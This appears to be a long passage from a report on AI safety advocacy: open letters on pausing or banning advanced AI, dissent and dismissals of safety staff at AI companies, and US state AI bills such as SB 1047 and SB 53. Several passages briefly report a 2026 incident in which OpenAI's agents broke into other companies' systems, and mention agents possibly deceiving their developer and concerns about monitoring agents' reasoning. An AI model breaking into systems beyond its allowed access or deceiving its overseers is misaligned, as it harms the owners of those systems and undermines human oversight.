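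Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. They also disagreed about whether a pause was desirable. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise, but more than a few considered it unrealistic or the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

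They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Most talked about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies, and did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. None thought AI could be left entirely to the free market.

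The interviews are weak evidence about the other 30,000 or so signatories, because the sample was small, three-quarters of the people approached did not contribute, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May 2023, when it was already clear that the companies were not pausing, so people may have played down earlier hopes. But the sample came from the experts whose names made the letter newsworthy. If even they did not expect the pause, and some did not want it, the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for a pause and better evidence that many people were worried.

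### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not suggest how to reduce it. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that people might object to small details in a longer text, and that he hoped the statement would lead others to think about policy.

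This time the heads of the leading companies signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed, as did Hinton, who had avoided criticising any company until he left Google that spring. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman and so one of the people the statement was meant to persuade, signed too. Musk and Wozniak did not sign, nor did anyone from Meta.

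Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, thought the letter's lack of detail was a large part of its appeal to executives, because they could draw attention to the power of their technology without accepting any limits on what they did next. That is probably too cynical about some of them, since Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter long before he had a chatbot to sell. But signing the new letter did not require any of them to change anything at work immediately.

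### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned on 22 October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a text almost as short but with a much stronger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the October launch.

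The statement does not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure public support. Its target is also unclear, because the press release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the statement refers to "essentially all" such tasks. A ban based on the press release would take effect earlier, perhaps much earlier. Russell, who signed the statement, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

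The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. A CAIS newsletter reported over 50,000 soon afterwards, and FLI's count reached 134,015 by some point in 2026. At least 5,000 of those signatures came through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Most signatories of the two 2023 letters were scientists, academics and executives. For its 2025 statement, FLI deliberately sought a wider range of people. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.) Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates gave the statement scientific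 credibility.

According to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, FLI chose Bannon and Beck partly to reach Trump's political base. Max Tegmark of FLI said that earlier arguments had been mostly "the nerds versus the nerds". He had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign, and the leaders of the main laboratories didn't sign. Tegmark said he sympathised with them because none could stop while the others kept going. He hoped to stigmatise the race enough that the government would step in.

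### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The declaration of March 2026, whose coalition the previous section described, is longer, with 33 principles, although early news reports, such as Dawn's, put the number at 34. Its supporters wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The principle on superintelligence repeats the 2025 prohibition almost word for word. Others would require an off-switch on powerful systems, forbid designs that can copy or improve themselves without human control, and make developers of highly autonomous systems undergo independent review before they start.

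The declaration's detail gave every group something to support, although it might have been expected to drive people away. The Project Liberty Institute, like the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, attached its own statement, in which it supported the declaration's "animating vision" but called for more work on liability and competition. Vardi also endorsed the declaration, three years after signing a letter he mostly disagreed with.

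FLI also supported the declaration with an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which had a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign began shortly before the declaration's launch and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Few earlier letters were probably accompanied by advertising on this scale in states far from Washington and Silicon Valley.

### What company heads will sign

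The heads of the three leading laboratories have signed some of these texts and avoided others.

| Text | What it asked for | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, January 2015 | More research on safe and useful AI | Hassabis signed; OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist |
| FLI pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training more powerful models | None signed |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority | All signed |
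| FLI superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until two conditions hold | None signed |
| Bioweapons letter, June 2026 | Laws to stop people using AI to make bioweapons | All signed |

Vagueness does not fully explain this, because the last of these, described in Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, asked for laws and all three men still signed it. A law against AI-assisted bioweapons would probably cost their companies far less than halting their main work. The cost to the signatory seems to be a better predictor of whether an executive signs than the precision of the text.

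Amodei went further in July 2026, when he was one of more than 1,200 AI company employees who asked the US government to help build the means to slow down AI development, as the software developer and blogger Simon Willison noted.

Opponents of restrictions also write open letters. Four days before the employees' appeal, Huang published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a defence of open models. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign. Huang had signed FLI's letter in 2015, when supporting AI safety did not yet mean accepting limits on selling chips or releasing models.

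LeCun had also signed in 2015, but in October 2026 he declined to join Hinton, Bengio and scientists from 34 countries in calling for a new body to set industry-wide safety standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The Polish news report *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* (TVN24) says the signatories also wanted the most advanced models kept off outside networks at first. LeCun blamed the recent escapes mainly on poor engineering.

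The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has become more willing to criticize a company by name. In 2023 it addressed all laboratories together, but in November 2026 it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, which attacks a single company for trying to build AI that can build better AI. Executives are unlikely to sign such a statement, but it may put more pressure on the company it names.

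### What followed the letters

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI's first letter, Musk announced a $10 million gift to fund FLI's grant programme. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reports that he had attended an FLI conference in Puerto Rico earlier that month with dozens of other signatories, so he might well have made the gift without the letter.

No major company paused after the March 2023 letter. Aguirre wrote a year later that companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk was quietly founding his own AI company around the time he signed. Governments did more. Within a year, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the Bletchley summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act.

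FLI can claim only part of the credit for this. Its FAQs from March 2023 list the AI Act among the laws it had already supported, so the Act was under way before the pause letter appeared. ChatGPT had also made AI a political subject by then. The letter may have sped things up, and FLI says that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used it to press member states for faster progress on AI ethics. The letter's effect on the summit is harder to judge because the summit also followed the extinction statement and months of news about chatbots.

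The other measures listed in the pause letter have had more success than its main demand. The FRONTIER Act's audits and its new Commerce Department official resemble items on that list. But many other people had proposed the same measures, so Congress may not have taken them from FLI.

No prohibition followed in the year after the superintelligence statement. Trump issued his order against state AI laws two months after the statement's launch, so Bannon's signature had evidently not changed White House policy. By September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations were calling for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls but wanted practical measures. The Hugging Face incident two months earlier is a more likely cause of the calls than the superintelligence statement of the previous autumn.

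There is some sign that lawmakers now use the statement's language. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that she pointed to repeated warnings from engineers and scientists inside the companies, while Senator Sanders cited Hinton by name. Neither quotation mentions a letter. Politicians may find it easier to quote one famous scientist than a list of thousands. If so, letters matter mainly because they show politicians whom to quote.

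### Objections and replies

Critics complain that open letters are not binding. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected in 2025 that FLI had not explained how a moratorium on superintelligence would work, and that enforcing one would be very difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people work out the details of a policy after they agree that they need it. The Center for AI Safety newsletter summarises the exchange. Ball is right that the statement would be useless as a bill. But the pause letter named a threshold, a duration and a fallback if companies refused, and the companies ignored it. More detail in the 2025 statement would probably have reduced the number of signatures without gaining any compliance.

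Critics also complain that warnings about all-powerful AI serve as advertising for the companies that sell it. This complaint applies best to the extinction statement, since several of its signatories were selling AI products. It is much weaker against the superintelligence statement, which asks those companies to give up their most ambitious product and which their leaders did not sign. FLI replied in 2023 that systems were becoming more capable whatever anyone called them, and admitted it might be wrong about how soon they would match humans.

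The objection that has most divided campaigners is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, responded to the CAIS statement by saying that the problem was what companies were doing in the name of AI, and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. FLI's pause letter had cited a paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others as evidence of AI's risks, so she had reason to feel that FLI was using her work for a cause she rejected.

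FLI answered that the two sets of concerns were compatible and that it had backed rules on both. Its letter mentioned propaganda and job losses, and many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed cared more about those than about extinction. This defense is weaker for the CAIS statement, which mentions no present harm. Bender criticized the omissions from the statement, which Hendrycks had kept short to avoid objections.

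## Employees, resignations and whistleblowers

Employees of AI companies have seen the safety tests and know how much time the reviewers had, while most people who sign open letters about AI have never worked at the companies they write about. Employees may notice warning signs well before the public does, as some at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face incident. They also give something up when they criticize their employer, so their criticism is closer to the costly signals described earlier than a professor's signature is.

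Most employees of AI companies stay quiet because they have a lot to lose by speaking out. They are paid partly in shares, which may be worth millions of dollars, and staff of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it. Someone who leaves may have to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the employer may have to leave the country if the job ends. Safety specialists have only a handful of other laboratories to apply to, and a reputation for leaking could put those laboratories off. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75 and famous, spoke freely only after leaving Google.

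### OpenAI's exit agreements

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team studied how to keep control of AI more capable than people. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November and later regretted it. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. But according to *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24, he said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in safety research.

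OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares he had already earned). The company backed down after the press covered the story, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. Of all the episodes here, this one changed a company's policy most clearly, but OpenAI gave up little, since by Altman's account it had never used the clause.

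### The right to warn

About two weeks after the exit agreements became public, on 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than they have to tell anyone. Until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

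1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and take away no vested equity in revenge for it.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

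Five of the 13 signatories still worked at one of the companies. Four of them, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. They had some reason for caution. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), senior OpenAI leaders had raised fears of retaliation by Altman before his brief removal in 2023.

Companies have accepted the first principle more than the others. OpenAI had already conceded much of it, and Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The fourth is much harder for a company to accept, because the employee would in practice decide when the other processes had failed. The signatories did offer a compromise in which employees would use an internal process first, once an adequate one existed.

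William Saunders, one of the 13, testified to the Senate that September that he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions" about artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Saunders, 2024). He wanted companies to share their test results. He also wanted an independent oversight body like the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

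In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 20 other experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from carrying out a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business (Goldman, 2025). The attorneys general had the power to block the plan. The next month, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control and said it had talked to both attorneys general.

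### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident, 1,134 people published the statement Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this is a request to prepare for coordination and would not change the pace of development now.

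The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The names of at least three Right to Warn signatories also appear on it, including Saunders, who was by then at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had objected to the superintelligence statement in 2025, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

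The wording committed the signatories to little, as their comments show. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban. Fortune (2026) suggests that the drafters kept the text vague with the government in mind. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials raised concerns.

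This was probably not dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, so both companies were in effect behind it. Anthropic's employees risked little by agreeing with their chief executive, and the signatories did not ask their employers to do anything. By contrast, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had refused, so those employees were asking their bosses to turn down business.

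Still, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity, but others probably doubted that management's support would protect them. A few signatories also criticized their own employers in their comments. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

A petition can still be useful when employers agree with it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might gain if everyone slowed down but any one that slowed alone would fall behind. Altman said after the Hugging Face incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If governments build the tools and a company then refuses to use them, its staff will be able to cite the petition against it.

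Politicians began citing the letter immediately. On 4 August Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, cited its signatories, by then more than 1,300, while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Mandatory rules went well beyond what the signatories had asked for.

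### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, six weeks after signing Pacing the Frontier alongside his chief executive. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a thread quoted by Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He claimed that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and expressed fear in private.

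Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while those at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's report *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives a long version of the thread, in which he is optimistic about a pacing agreement among American laboratories but thinks that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

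*Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, on the Greek site Reporter.gr, reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment and that Coxon considered the company's safety work sincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10 percent. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that he thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on course to have one.

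This supports Coxon's claim about what people inside believe, at least for one senior person. It doesn't settle whether resigning was right, since Hubinger accepted the same facts and stayed. Coxon admitted that his departure would not slow the race. The resignation attracted attention, and Amodei published his essay on pacing four days later, though the two may have had little to do with each other, since Anthropic's leaders had given similar warnings before.

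### The dismissals at OpenAI

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major models, resigned in late September after more than three years. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he described a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". Nuclear engineers and airlines plan for failure with layers of backup, and he thought AI companies were far less rigorous with a technology that could do more harm. He also said the company moved too fast for him to change it from inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

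OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, monitoring models earlier in training, and pausing or holding back models when necessary. In the Los Angeles Times article, Robinson told the Associated Press that self-policing like that in the White House accord left companies a lot of freedom at a time when new generations of models were only weeks apart.

Days after he left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that the company confirmed the dismissals on 1 October and said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

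The three published their accounts on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). All three also denied being the source of a news article about security worries over OpenAI's latest model.

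OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also agreed that the industry should keep its models monitorable and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement.

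Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, so it published no evidence, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. The remaining staff know that three colleagues who worked with outside safety groups lost their jobs without a public explanation. That matters for the embedded evaluators OpenAI has promised to admit, because they will depend on employees' willingness to talk to them.

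### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI employees is legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak's job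 would probably have qualified, but probably not Coxon's.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would cover reports of what they reasonably believe to be security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if that failure broke no other law. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January. Grassley's party will then lose the Senate majority, and he will lose the chair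 of the Judiciary Committee, although a bill with support in both parties could be reintroduced quickly.

Even together, the two measures would leave large gaps. Both cover reports to government or within the company, so they would do little for an employee who goes to a newspaper or shares material with a private evaluator such as METR. Korbak and Balesni say they were dismissed over sharing of this kind. Coxon's complaint that the whole race is reckless may be too general to count as a specific danger.

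Employees would also have to show why they lost their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees draw their own conclusions.

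### What dissent can change

Companies have been most willing to relax the terms under which employees may speak, and much slower to change what they build or how fast they build it. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Staff had been warning about haste since at least 2024.

Employees who resign also lose access to the inside knowledge that makes them worth hearing. Robinson could describe OpenAI's culture with authority in September, but he will know less about each new model, and his successor may be more patient with management. Employees who stay keep that access but may not be free to share what they know. A law protecting confidential reports to a regulator would help them do so, if the regulator had the staff to understand the reports and the power to act on them.

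## Campaigns for and against laws in the United States

California's protection for AI whistleblowers is part of SB 53, which passed in 2025 after its supporters had failed with a much stricter bill the year before. A campaign group that wants such a law first needs a legislator to introduce it, and often helps write the text. The group finds expert witnesses for committee hearings and collects letters from allies, whom committee staff name in their analysis for members. The legislator amends the bill, sometimes many times, to win votes or satisfy critics. If both chambers pass it, the group asks the governor to sign it.

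Opponents can intervene at every stage after a bill is drafted. They testify at hearings, propose amendments, send members a "floor alert" before the vote and ask the governor for a veto. A bill must get through every stage to become law, so opponents need to succeed only once. Since 2025 they have also had help from the White House, which has pressured state legislators and tried to override laws that states have passed.

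### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice (since renamed Encode), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, lists technology companies and labour organisations among the supporters. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, as did a coalition of industry associations.

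The bill covered models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, assess its risks and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill did not go as far as requiring licenses. It also did not ban models above a certain size.

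Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people didn't have to believe in an "AI-terminator" to support the bill. He said AI could also help hackers take down critical infrastructure or help someone design a biological weapon. This was a sensible way to build a majority, since few legislators would have wanted to defend a law aimed only at a threat that sounded like science fiction.

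Wiener made large concessions on 15 August 2024, which Calvin lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in their position, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. They would face civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a supervisory board and enlarged it from five members to nine. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill.

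Some of the changes made the bill stronger. With no agency left to receive developers' safety plans and audit reports, Wiener changed the bill to require developers to publish them, with redactions, and to send them to the attorney general. Auditors would also have to follow binding rules and could pay penalties for knowingly false reports. The duty to publish a safety plan later became the main requirement of SB 53.

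The concessions did not win over the main opponents. Eight days later, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. The Chamber accepted that Wiener had dealt with a few complaints, such as the threat of perjury charges. But it argued that developers would still be liable for what other people did with their models, and compared this to holding an engine's designer responsible for every car built with it. It thought this liability would stop companies from releasing large open models.

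Calvin said the amended rule would make a developer liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. The Chamber's description was therefore too broad. But its concern about open models was reasonable, because a developer cannot withdraw one after release, and a court might decide that the original model had materially enabled whatever a criminal later trained it to do.

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Economic Security California Action then urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, in a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, while the Chamber of Commerce and others asked him to veto it. He vetoed it on 29 September.

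Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or sensitive data. The first objection implies that the bill was too narrow, and the second that it was too broad. The Chamber had made much the same two complaints in August.

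The resemblance does not prove that the Chamber persuaded Newsom, who rejected its main alternative of leaving the matter to Washington. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

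### SB 53 and the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In June 2025 it recommended more public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used SB 53 to carry out these recommendations, so vetoing it would have been awkward for Newsom.

The Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund among the sponsors of California's SB 53. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists about 50 supporters, including the state's union federation, the University of California and the California Democratic Party. Anthropic also supported the bill. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and the Assembly by 45 to 7 in September.

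Despite these majorities, Wiener cut the bill heavily in its last week. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says he did so "to address opposition concerns". He removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the annual revenue above which the full set of duties would apply from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department would send recommendations to the legislature on which developers to cover. Wiener did not need these cuts to pass the bill, so he was probably trying to satisfy the governor, who had vetoed the previous bill after it also passed easily.

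Another late amendment stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. Campaigners who oppose federal preemption of state law had accepted this limit on local governments, though few California towns were likely to write such rules.

The table compares SB 1047 and SB 53 with the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act. The opening section describes the Act's tiers, audits and emergency orders.

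| Duty or power | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (passed 2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Survived, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, and the plan must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Public report on each new model | No | Added | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yes | Dropped; developers describe how they use outside assessors | Yearly, plus a permanent verifier for the largest developers |
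| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Dropped | No general ban, but the commerce secretary may suspend a model |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Dropped | No |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Yes | Dropped | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Shrank: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | Yes, to a new federal official |
| Reports on risks from models in internal use | No separate duty | Added: confidential summaries, normally every three months | Yes |
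| Whistleblower protection | Employees, with lighter rules for contractors | Shrank: only employees who work on the risk of safety incidents | None in the sponsor's summary |

In 2025, SB 53 kept most of the 2024 bill's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its other requirements for developers. After one of Wiener's late cuts, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury. That cut soon looked more important than it had at the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident to California. It might have had one if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, brought back audits, and its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring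 an injury.

Newsom signed SB 53 that autumn. The law still defines frontier models by computing power, which he had criticised in 2024, so that objection cannot have been decisive. The bill had become much cheaper for companies to comply with, and most of them already published something like a safety plan. Either fact could explain his signature at least as well as the change in evidence he had asked for.

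New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill in the Assembly, lost his race for Congress in 2026. In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which the Washington Examiner describes as making developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable. Rep. Trahan's office treats SB 315, RAISE and SB 53 as closely related laws. They are similar, so a company that complies with one will have done much of the work needed to comply with the others.

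### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to manage technology sales at Google, proposed a largely similar bill in Utah, a conservative state. HB 286 covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As in California, the heaviest duties fell on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

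Fiefia also added a provision, absent from SB 53, that would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Child safety is popular with Republicans, which may have helped the bill pass its House committee with no votes against it.

On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the majority leader of the Utah Senate. The letter, which Broadband Breakfast quotes from the news site The Next Web, called HB 286 "an unfixable bill". The White House offered Fiefia nothing to negotiate over. California's business groups had described SB 1047 in similar terms, but they later took a position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, which gave Wiener room to negotiate.

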